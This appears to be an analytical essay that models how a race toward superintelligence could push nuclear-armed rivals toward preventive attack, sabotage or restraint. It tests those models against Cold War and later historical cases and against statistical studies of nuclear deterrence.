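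Progress in AI has changed speed before. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Seven months of progress is therefore about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one. Neither figure can be used as A, because the index measures test results rather than military power.

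Military effectiveness also changes more slowly than AI models do, because of the production and training delays that Fearon points to. If AI doubled the effectiveness of a tenth of the leading state's forces and left the rest unchanged, r would rise by only 10 percent, assuming that effectiveness adds up across forces. The lagging state might then match the improvement before the leading state had extended it to the rest of its forces.

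A lead could be worth more than this if the new capability affected everything at once. Software that disabled an enemy's communications might make all of the attacker's existing forces more effective, and a state with more chips could run many more copies of an equally good model. But the resulting larger r would still measure only the conventional balance, not how many of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

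## How fear of the weaker state's first strike affects the leading state

The analysis so far has assumed that the rival waits while the leading state chooses when to attack. But a rival that can see the gap growing may strike first, before it loses the ability to protect itself. If the leading state expects this, waiting becomes more dangerous for it too.

### When the lagging state would attack

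Suppose the lagging state believes there is a chance z that its rival will dominate it if it does nothing. Domination would be a loss of H. An attack has a chance y of stopping this, and its expected cost is c. Attacking is better than waiting when

yzH > c.

The cost c includes the nuclear risk, so c = I + qD, where I and D are now the lagging state's own losses and q is the chance that its attack leads to nuclear war. Suppose the loss from domination, H, is 10, the loss from nuclear devastation, D, is 20, and I is 0.4. If z is 50 percent and y is 40 percent, the attack prevents an expected loss of 2. The attack is worthwhile if c is less than 2, which requires q to be below 8 percent.

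The leading state in the worked example would not accept a risk of nuclear escalation above 4.5 percent. The lagging state would accept a higher risk because it is trying to avoid a very large loss, while the leading state would be attacking for a gain. These numbers are again illustrative.

### How fear passes from one state to the other

The feedback between the two states has four steps, and nuclear weapons affect each of them.

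1. The leading state gets better at finding missiles or intercepting them, and the lagging state's fear, z, rises. If the lagging state is confident that enough of its warheads would survive an attack, z stays low and the process stops here.
2. The lagging state compares attacking now with waiting. Fear of retaliation holds it back. But its own arsenal also protects it from an all-out response to a limited attack, and it expects to lose that protection. The arsenal therefore gives it a deadline.
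3. The leading state sees that its rival may attack, so peace is no longer worth 0 to it. If it sees a 25 percent chance of an attack that would cost it 1, peace is worth −0.25. At q = 3 percent, the gap it needs before attacking falls from 2.4 to 1.6. The highest q it will accept rises from 4.5 to 5.75 percent.
4. The lagging state sees that its rival now has more reason to attack, and z rises again.

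The third step holds only if the leading state's attack would remove the danger. If the rival could still hit back just as hard, attacking would only make the loss happen sooner.

These steps do not have to end in war. Suppose bad news raises the chance of an attack by the lagging state by 10 percentage points, and each state then raises its chance of attacking by half of any rise it sees in the other's. The leading state adds 5 points, then the lagging state adds 2.5. The increases keep shrinking, and their totals settle at about 13 points for the lagging state and 7 for the leading state. If each state instead raised its chance by nine-tenths of the other's rise, the totals would be about 53 points for the lagging state and 47 for the leading state.

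How strongly a state responds to the fear of attack depends on how much it gains by striking first. Suppose that in a nuclear crisis the leading state would lose 50 if its rival struck first and nothing if neither side struck. If it would still lose 45 after striking first itself, it should strike only if it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If better targeting cut that 45 to 10, it would need to be only more than 20 percent sure. The lagging state can't disarm its rival, so it might lose 48 by striking first and 50 if it waited and was attacked, and it would need to be more than 96 percent sure.

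A large lead in disarming weapons therefore makes the leading state quicker than its rival to launch a nuclear strike. The weaker state knows this, and so may come to believe that an attack is certain. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground may be tempted to automate its launch decisions.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon thinks that mutual fear of a first strike, in an intense crisis or the first days of a war, is more likely to cause a nuclear first strike than a planned attack in peacetime. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that states have less reason to fear losing them. In the same volume, Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than leaders can intervene, and hotlines may be too slow to help.

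### The Manhattan Trap argument

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman apply the lagging state's motive for striking first to a race for superintelligence. They accept two assumptions made by supporters of an American race: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because if China believes an American project would end its nuclear deterrent, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished.

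An all-out attack would invite the nuclear retaliation that China wants to avoid. But China might think it could keep a smaller attack limited, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Such an attack would be preventive war, though Katzke and Futerman, like Brundage, call it preemptive.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war:

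- Its rivals could fail to see why superintelligence matters. But then they would not be racing, and the main reason for an American race would disappear.
- It could hide its progress. This would be hard, because a large project uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and staff that spies can watch.
- Its rivals could believe they had a good chance of winning. This requires a very close race, in which the United States has no spare time for safety.

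Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal American AI models, it can keep up and has less reason to attack, but the United States gets little from its spending. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that theft would probably keep leads small. If security prevents theft, China may see force as its only option. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

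Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a set of payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. The required trust is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. A government that expected to win safely and dominate its rival would value racing alone much more, and if it valued it above 10, it would race even against a rival that held back.

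The argument is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive and also expects China to accept it quietly. It can't show how likely war is, because it assumes the decisive advantage. It also depends on progress happening at a particular speed. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would leave time to notice and respond.

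### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the same fear could keep the peace. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, which should discourage it from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major AI powers.

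A rival could begin with espionage and then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to missile strikes on them, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to hide the early sabotage.

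Sabotage exposes the lagging state to a much smaller expected loss than war does. Suppose a cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of stopping the project and an expected loss, including nuclear risk, of 0.09. With H = 10, it is worthwhile once z is above 4.5 percent. An attack with a 40 percent chance of success and an expected loss of 1 is worthwhile only once z is above 25 percent. If the lagging state acts at all, it will therefore probably start with sabotage, long before it is frightened enough to go to war.

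Sabotage could make war less likely by giving the lagging state another way to slow its rival. It could also start a war if the leading state mistakes it for the opening of a larger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each level of attack means and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

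Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates acceptable from dangerous progress.

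The number of targets matters less if the aim is only delay. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it slows American AI development by at least six months. The American lead is about seven months by some estimates, so a six-month delay could remove most of it if Chinese work continued. But Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. China might therefore have to offer to slow down as well.

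Delaney divides the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it takes effective action, and if it acts, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage works as deterrence. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that deterrence by sabotage could fail dangerously even if the lagging state's threat is real.

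### Reasons to doubt that the lagging state would attack

The lagging state's leaders will act on the forecasts only if they believe them, and Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence. Specialists also disagree about how much power it would bring. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone had superintelligence. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent. In the example where an attack requires a z of 25 percent, a government that agreed with Delaney might attack, while one that agreed with his reader would not.

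The size of the lead may also be hard to judge. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what the models inside it can do. Delaney thinks more openness would probably make war less likely, though he warns that a government might become more frightened when it learned how far behind it was. Secrecy can hide a dangerous lead until it is too late for a rival to attack, but it can also make the rival imagine a lead that doesn't exist.

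The leading state can also advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war to the weaker state. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter the leading state, because it doesn't know which step will provoke a war.

Attacking a nuclear-armed leader would be very dangerous for the lagging state, even if it believed everything it had heard. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, especially when the attack might not end the programme. They do not rule it out, because governments have risked nuclear war before to avoid a serious loss of power. They think the risk would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war over AI.

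The lagging state usually has better options than attacking. If it can keep its deterrent working by hiding its missiles or building more of them, as Fearon expects, it has little reason to start a war. The danger would come mainly from a lagging state that did not trust its countermeasures or thought it had no time to complete them.

### Whether a promise of restraint could remove the fear

The leading state could try to reduce z by promising not to use its advantage to destroy its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, models the conditions under which such a promise would work. The leading state is either restrained, with nothing to gain from dominating its rival, or aggressive. It knows which it is, but the lagging state doesn't. The game has three stages:

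1. The leading state sends a signal of restraint that carries a cost, m.
2. The lagging state sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. War ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state gains W by doing so, and the lagging state loses H. If the leading state holds back, both get 0.

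(Patell and Guest write W as V_D and H as V_B.) H is larger than c, so the lagging state would rather fight than face certain domination, but it prefers peace to both.

Suppose c = 4, W = 6 and H = 10. If the leading state incurs the penalty m only when it breaks its promise, then with a penalty of 6 or more, even an aggressive state would gain nothing by dominating its rival. The lagging state can therefore safely wait, even though it can't tell which kind of state it faces because both kinds make the same promise.

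The leading state can't calm its rival by accepting a loss that it bears whatever it does later. Suppose the loss is 2. If accepting it prevents war, a restrained state gets −2 instead of −4, while an aggressive one gets 4 instead of −4. The aggressive state gains more from calming its rival, so it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept.

A promise can reveal which kind of state is making it only in the unusual case where an aggressive state would refuse to make it. For that to happen, the aggressive state must be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once, and the penalty must be at least W + c, or 10 in the example.

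It is hard to find a penalty for breaking its promise that would still hurt the leading state after it has gained so much power. Patell and Guest doubt that concern for its reputation would be enough, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to. Financial penalties might also be too weak, because a sum that looks enormous today could seem small after rapid economic growth.

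They find a deposit more promising. The leading state would hand over valuable assets in advance and get them back only if it kept its word. They also suggest building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But the rival would have to verify that nobody had removed this rule and that no secret system lacked it.

The leading state's intentions can also change. If a restrained government becomes aggressive with probability z before it gains the advantage, and the penalty is too small to stop it by then, the lagging state will wait only if

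z ≤ c/H.

In the example, this limit is 40 percent. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that new leaders would abandon restraint, the promise would keep the peace for four years but not for five, because the total chance would then reach 41 percent. The limit also depends on the cost of an attack. If the lagging state could stop its rival with sabotage at a cost of 0.5, it would accept only a 5 percent chance of a change. A promise that prevents a war may therefore not prevent sabotage.

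In reality, the lagging state would also be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether its rival would get it. If it put each of these chances at 50 percent, and the chance that its rival would use the advantage at 40 percent, z would be only 10 percent. A modest promise might then be enough, or none might be needed. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty more realistic than the hardest version of their game.

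The model assumes that a preventive war always stops the leading state. If such a war succeeded only half the time, the lagging state in the example would wait at any z up to 80 percent. The model also doesn't let the leading state strike first, so it covers the lagging state's fear but not the leading state's response to that fear.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry more resilient. This approach doesn't depend on trusting the rival. Better defences would reduce a country's own fear, and a more resilient industry would make a rival's attack less likely to succeed.

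### Whether the danger peaks before the lead is decisive

As the gap grows, the lagging state has more to fear but becomes less able to do anything about it, so its motive to attack may be strongest at a moderate gap. The table tests this assuming z = 1 − 1/r and y = 1/(1 + r), with H = 10 and an expected attack cost of 1. The last column uses the worked example for the leading state, with k = 2 and q = 3 percent, and leaves out that state's fear of its rival.

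| Technological gap r | Lagging state's fear of domination | Chance that its attack works | Lagging state's gain from attacking | Leading state's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 40% | 0.33 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 67% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 80% | 17% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | −0.18 | 0.28 |

The lagging state would attack at any gap from about 1.3 to 7.7, and its motive is strongest at 2.4. The leading state would attack only above 2.4, so both would rather attack than wait between 2.4 and 7.7, and only the leading state would above 7.7.

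This pattern is sensitive to the assumptions. The lagging state's leaders would not attack, whatever the size of the lead, if they believed the forecasts half as much or if the chance of their attack turning nuclear were 7 percent instead of 3. But if data centres remained easy to hit however large the lead became, the lagging state's motive to attack would keep growing until the lead was decisive.

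Fear of a first strike can also lead the leading state to attack sooner. In the earlier example, where the gap starts at 1.5 and grows by 20 percent a year, the leading state did best to wait about seven years. Suppose it now faces a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that would cause it a loss of 1, and striking first would remove that danger. It then does best to attack after about two years, when the gap is only 2.2. Without this fear, it would still prefer peace at that gap. A lagging state that understood this would have to act even sooner.

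A larger lead can therefore make both states attack earlier, and the most dangerous period can come before the lead is decisive. But this requires the weaker state to expect the lead to become decisive and to think an attack could still succeed with losses it could bear.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They find that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. On this view, the greater danger comes later, from an attack by the leading state after it has built AGI. Its lead might still not be decisive then, since a state could have the only AGI and be unable to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons.

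The leading state could put its data centres underground to make an attack on its AI programme less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and the site would be open to sabotage throughout. The lagging state would also see the construction and know roughly when its chance to attack would end.

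## What states with a large military lead have done

After 1945, the United States was in much the same position as the leading state in models of preventive war. It had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not, and it expected to lose this advantage. Some of its officials wanted to go to war before that happened, but the United States did not attack. This case and later ones can show which gains and losses leaders weighed, although there are too few cases to estimate p or q.

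### The United States during its nuclear monopoly and early superiority

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the first Soviet test in August 1949, so until then it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation. In the worked example, a lead of about 10 percent is enough to justify an attack when there is no such risk. The United States kept a large lead after its monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had about five. By 1955 the totals were about 2,400 and 200.

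According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but American leaders were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with a national ideal of never striking first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, openly called for a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the best-known history of this debate, shows that officials took the idea seriously well into the 1950s. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment, but by the end of 1954 his government had formally rejected preventive war.

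American leaders held back partly because they doubted the bombs would win a war. According to the historian David Holloway, a military committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then built this assumption into their emergency war plan. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, added that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after such an attack. The United States therefore had a much larger lead in bombs than in the ability to win a war, which is what r measures.

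American leaders expected the Soviet Union to retaliate with conventional forces against American allies. Suppose the United States valued victory at 1 and a Soviet occupation of Western Europe at −2. Even if victory were certain and there were no nuclear risk, a 50 percent chance of that occupation would cancel the gain.

Victory may also have been worth less than it is in the models. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a defeated country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications. Conquest adds to a state's resources in Fearon's model, but Eisenhower expected it to bring starvation and disorder that someone would have to deal with.

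Trachtenberg also finds that American leaders became bolder as their forces grew. In late 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, they avoided widening the war partly because they thought the United States was not ready for a general war. By 1953, after a large military build-up, they were more willing to risk one. The military balance affected their decisions, but not enough to make them start a preventive war.

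This may be partly because the United States could expect its nuclear arsenal to protect it even after its rival caught up, as in the earlier example of a declining leader with nuclear weapons.

### First-strike planning in the 1961 Berlin crisis

By 1961 the Soviet Union could hit American cities, though its nuclear force was much smaller than that of the United States. In June its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a new settlement for West Berlin by December. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the Western allies could not have held it for long with conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* argues that nuclear superiority helps mainly in crises like this one, when the state under pressure has weak conventional forces and threatens to escalate as a last resort.

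*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) presents the planning papers from that summer and autumn. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. According to The American Prospect (1994), the Soviet Union had four such missiles in place, while the United States had 185 and more than 3,400 deliverable bombs.

In 1961, the American war plan called for a huge attack on the Soviet Union, its allies and China. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) cites a military estimate from that June, which put the deaths at half of the Soviet population of 217 million. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, proposed preparing a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet long-range missiles, for use if fighting broke out over Berlin. He hoped that the Soviet government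 would spare American cities if its own were still standing, so his plan allowed for the survival of some Soviet weapons.

That was realistic. If an attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launch sites, it would have only a 12 percent chance of destroying all 20. The Soviet Union also had bombers, and shorter-range missiles that could hit Western Europe.

Kennedy asked his commanders whether a limited first strike was feasible and how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles. The answer was up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby, but only five to ten minutes if they were on alert with their missiles fuelled. An attack was therefore most likely to succeed before a crisis, when Kennedy had no reason to order one.

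General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, doubted that the Soviet Union had so few launch pads. He recommended striking first if general nuclear war became inevitable. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan. Kennedy never received the limited option, and Burr concludes that he cared more about finding ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2014) recounts that Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race", after a briefing that July on the likely deaths in a nuclear war.

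Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the American advantage. The speech can't have caused Khrushchev's decision, but he already knew how few missiles he had, so American superiority may still have influenced him.

### American plans to attack China's nuclear programme

In 1963 the gap between the United States and China was even wider. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and China had none. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how close American officials came to attacking China's nuclear programme. Kennedy feared a nuclear China would be "intolerable", and he told his National Security Council that slowing the programme was the main purpose of test-ban talks with the Soviet Union.

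In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from blockades and sabotage to a single tactical nuclear weapon. They warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone, and thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to raise the subject in July, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites by air without the Chinese shooting down their planes. A conventional bombing plan completed in December needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

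Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against attacking. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. He also saw four problems with an attack:

- The United States might not know where all the targets were.
- Success would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years.
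- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack.

The second problem greatly reduces G. If each year is worth 90 percent as much as the year before, delaying the programme by four or five years is worth only 34 to 41 percent as much as stopping it permanently.

The first problem also proved serious. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they focused on a suspected reactor at Baotou. But the bomb used enriched uranium, which China had been producing at Lanzhou since January 1964. Relying on faulty intelligence, Johnson had said that China might be unable to complete the Lanzhou plant. Even a completely successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the uranium untouched.

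On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson agreed. They left open the possibility of an attack if war broke out for other reasons, and approached the Soviet Union again, also without success. Johnson was also running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

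George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that Robert Johnson had paid too little attention to the danger that other countries would follow China in building nuclear weapons. Rathjens also thought that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. Burr and Richelson side with Johnson because China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power, though the officials who chose restraint in 1964 could not be sure that it would.

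### Soviet threats to China in 1969

In 1969, the Soviet Union had an opportunity to attack China's nuclear programme, but China, the weaker state, started the fighting. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao wanted to deter a Soviet attack by showing that China could not be bullied. Soviet leaders saw the ambush only as aggression. After a much larger battle on 15 March, the Soviet Union offered talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

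China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. Most Soviet military specialists did not think China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The conventional balance was less one-sided. China had about 59 divisions along the border against 27 to 34 Soviet ones, although the Soviet troops were far better equipped.

Soviet leaders feared a long war against China's huge army, which might threaten Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, recalled that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack. Another officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that this would mean world war, and that a smaller attack would leave China able to fight on. Shevchenko's memoir is weak evidence of a debate at this level, but it is consistent with Chinese strategy at the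 time. Mao doubted that his few nuclear weapons would deter an attack, and threatened an endless "people's war" instead.

The attack inequality can explain Soviet restraint without assuming any nuclear risk. If a long war would have done the Soviet Union as much harm (I) as victory was worth (G), even a certain victory would have brought no net gain.

Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, though they may have thought harder about a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union probably made the threats to force China to negotiate. China ignored them at first. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat, whom the National Security Archive identifies as a KGB officer, asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August the head of the CIA told reporters that the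 Soviet Union had been asking other governments similar questions. China ordered preparations for war the same day and agreed to a high-level meeting in September.

Gerson calls this a rare success for *nuclear compellence*, the use of nuclear threats to make a rival do something. The threats got the Soviet Union the negotiations it wanted, but they also raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. Chinese leaders became afraid of a surprise attack during the talks, and in October they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so.

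China's ambush on Zhenbao is a problem for models in which the weaker state carefully weighs its gain against the nuclear risk. The Asia Society (2024) concludes that nuclear deterrence mattered little in China's decisions to use force, and Gerson finds the same for this ambush. Mao seems to have thought the attack was too small to lead to a major war.

### Attacks on rivals without nuclear weapons

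The United States has attacked weaker rivals when they had no nuclear weapons. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq and took Baghdad in about three weeks. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which had a nuclear programme but no bomb. In both cases, fear that the rival would later have nuclear weapons was one of the reasons for war, so both wars were at least partly preventive. The United States has not attacked North Korea since that country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

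This contrast supports the idea that nuclear weapons protect weak states, but it exaggerates their effect, because North Korea's nuclear weapons strengthened a deterrent that already existed. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the United States considered bombing the country's reactor at Yongbyon and decided against it. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China.

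| Leading state and rival | Could the rival retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Other retaliation to expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | Soviet conquest of Western Europe | No attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1961 | Yes, with a small force | Conventional attacks in Europe | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
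| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Only if some weapons survived | A long conventional war | Border fighting and threats |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Probably not | Bombardment of Seoul | No attack |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | No | Possible chemical attacks on troops | Invasion |
| United States, Israel and Iran, 2026 | No | Missiles against Israel and American bases | War |

In the table, both full-scale wars were against states without nuclear weapons, but the leading state held back in three other cases without a clear nuclear threat. The absence of nuclear retaliation therefore makes attack easier but is not enough to cause it. In those three cases, the rival could do great harm to American allies or bases with conventional weapons, much more than Iraq could.

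Iraq also shows that a leading state can win a war quickly and still lose a great deal. The occupation lasted more than eight years, and about 4,500 American troops died. A government that counted only the invasion would have greatly underestimated I.

A state that wants nuclear weapons for protection may be in most danger just before it gets them, because its rival can see that attacking will soon become much riskier. This is the simplest form of the preventive motive for war. It led Kennedy to consider attacking China, but his successor, Lyndon Johnson, did not attack.

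### Fighting between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil. Indian forces recaptured most of the posts between May and July 1999, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. By most estimates the fighting killed at least 1,000 soldiers, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war.

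In the Kargil war, India could have relieved pressure on its troops by attacking supply routes on the Pakistani side of the Line of Control, but it ordered its forces not to cross. Pakistani planners may have counted on this restraint, which would make Kargil an example of the stability–instability paradox.

India and Pakistan fought under much looser limits in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and attacked nine sites, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, both sides used drones and missiles, and India hit several Pakistani air bases. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

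India spends roughly eight times as much on its military as Pakistan, but in neither conflict did it try to conquer territory or overthrow the Pakistani government. This fits the fear-of-defeat argument, since those aims would give Pakistan the strongest reason to use nuclear weapons. Foreign pressure and the cost of a longer war also favoured restraint. The attacks on air bases suggest that the two sides have not settled on a fixed limit. Each time India hits a new kind of target and Pakistan does not use nuclear weapons, India's leaders may become more confident that they can go further.

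### Whether nuclear-armed pairs fight fewer wars

Statistical studies compare many pairs of states, year by year, to try to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from other causes. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus used data from the late nineteenth century to about 2000 and found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to go to war with each other than two states without nuclear weapons, although they had more small disputes.

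Bell and Miller re-examined these results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They point out that the earlier work implied pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In 2013, they had explained that a computational error inflated this effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and neither more nor less prone to small conflicts.

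"Not significantly less likely" does not mean that nuclear weapons have no effect. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, which have had a combined total of about 1,500 years (pair-years) in which to fight. If Kargil is the only war among them, and wars occur at random at a constant rate, a rough calculation puts the 95 percent range for the true rate between about one war per 270 pair-years and one per 59,000. The data are therefore consistent with either a huge effect or a very small one. Many of the pairs, such as Britain and France, would also have been very unlikely to fight without nuclear weapons.

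There are more data on pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller find that these pairs have more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because states expand their interests after they acquire nuclear weapons. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) disputes this, criticising Bell and Miller for including every pair of states and for pooling pairs that differ in important ways. For example, the United States has more disputes than Sweden and would probably have more even without nuclear weapons. An analysis that ignores such differences may attribute conflicts to nuclear weapons when they result from being a great power. With other methods, the emboldening effect is less robust, but a deterrent effect remains.

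Rivals that are kept from fighting directly may also fight indirectly instead. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. They think earlier studies gave mixed results partly because those studies left out such conflicts. On this evidence, counting only direct wars overstates how peaceful nuclear rivals are.

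Most of these studies also treat an arsenal that a rival could destroy in one attack as equal to one that would certainly survive. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares nuclear-armed states by how strong an incentive they have to strike first. In his model, a stronger incentive makes conventional war much less likely, because a small war could easily become nuclear. The 1969 Sino-Soviet clashes fit this poorly, because the two states fought even though China's nuclear forces were very vulnerable. They did, however, keep the fighting far below full war.

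### Whether nuclear superiority helps in a crisis

A leading state might not need war if its nuclear superiority could win concessions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 cases of one nuclear-armed state facing another in a crisis and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that a state with superiority is more willing to accept risk because it expects to lose less in a nuclear war. In the same journal issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other threats, and that nuclear superiority did not make success more likely.

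Kroenig studies who wins crises, and a state can win one by defending what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann study threats meant to make the other side change something. Nuclear superiority might help a state defend what it has but not help it force a change. Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it looks, because he counts each pair of states twice, once from each side, and several pairs come from the same crisis.

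*Survivability, Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, revisits both studies and argues that having forces that can survive an attack matters more than having a larger arsenal. Charles Glaser criticises Kroenig's explanation in a roundtable on the review forum H-Diplo/ISSF. He thinks Kroenig underestimates how much of the stronger state's society a smaller arsenal could destroy, and points out that in many crises nobody considers using nuclear weapons.

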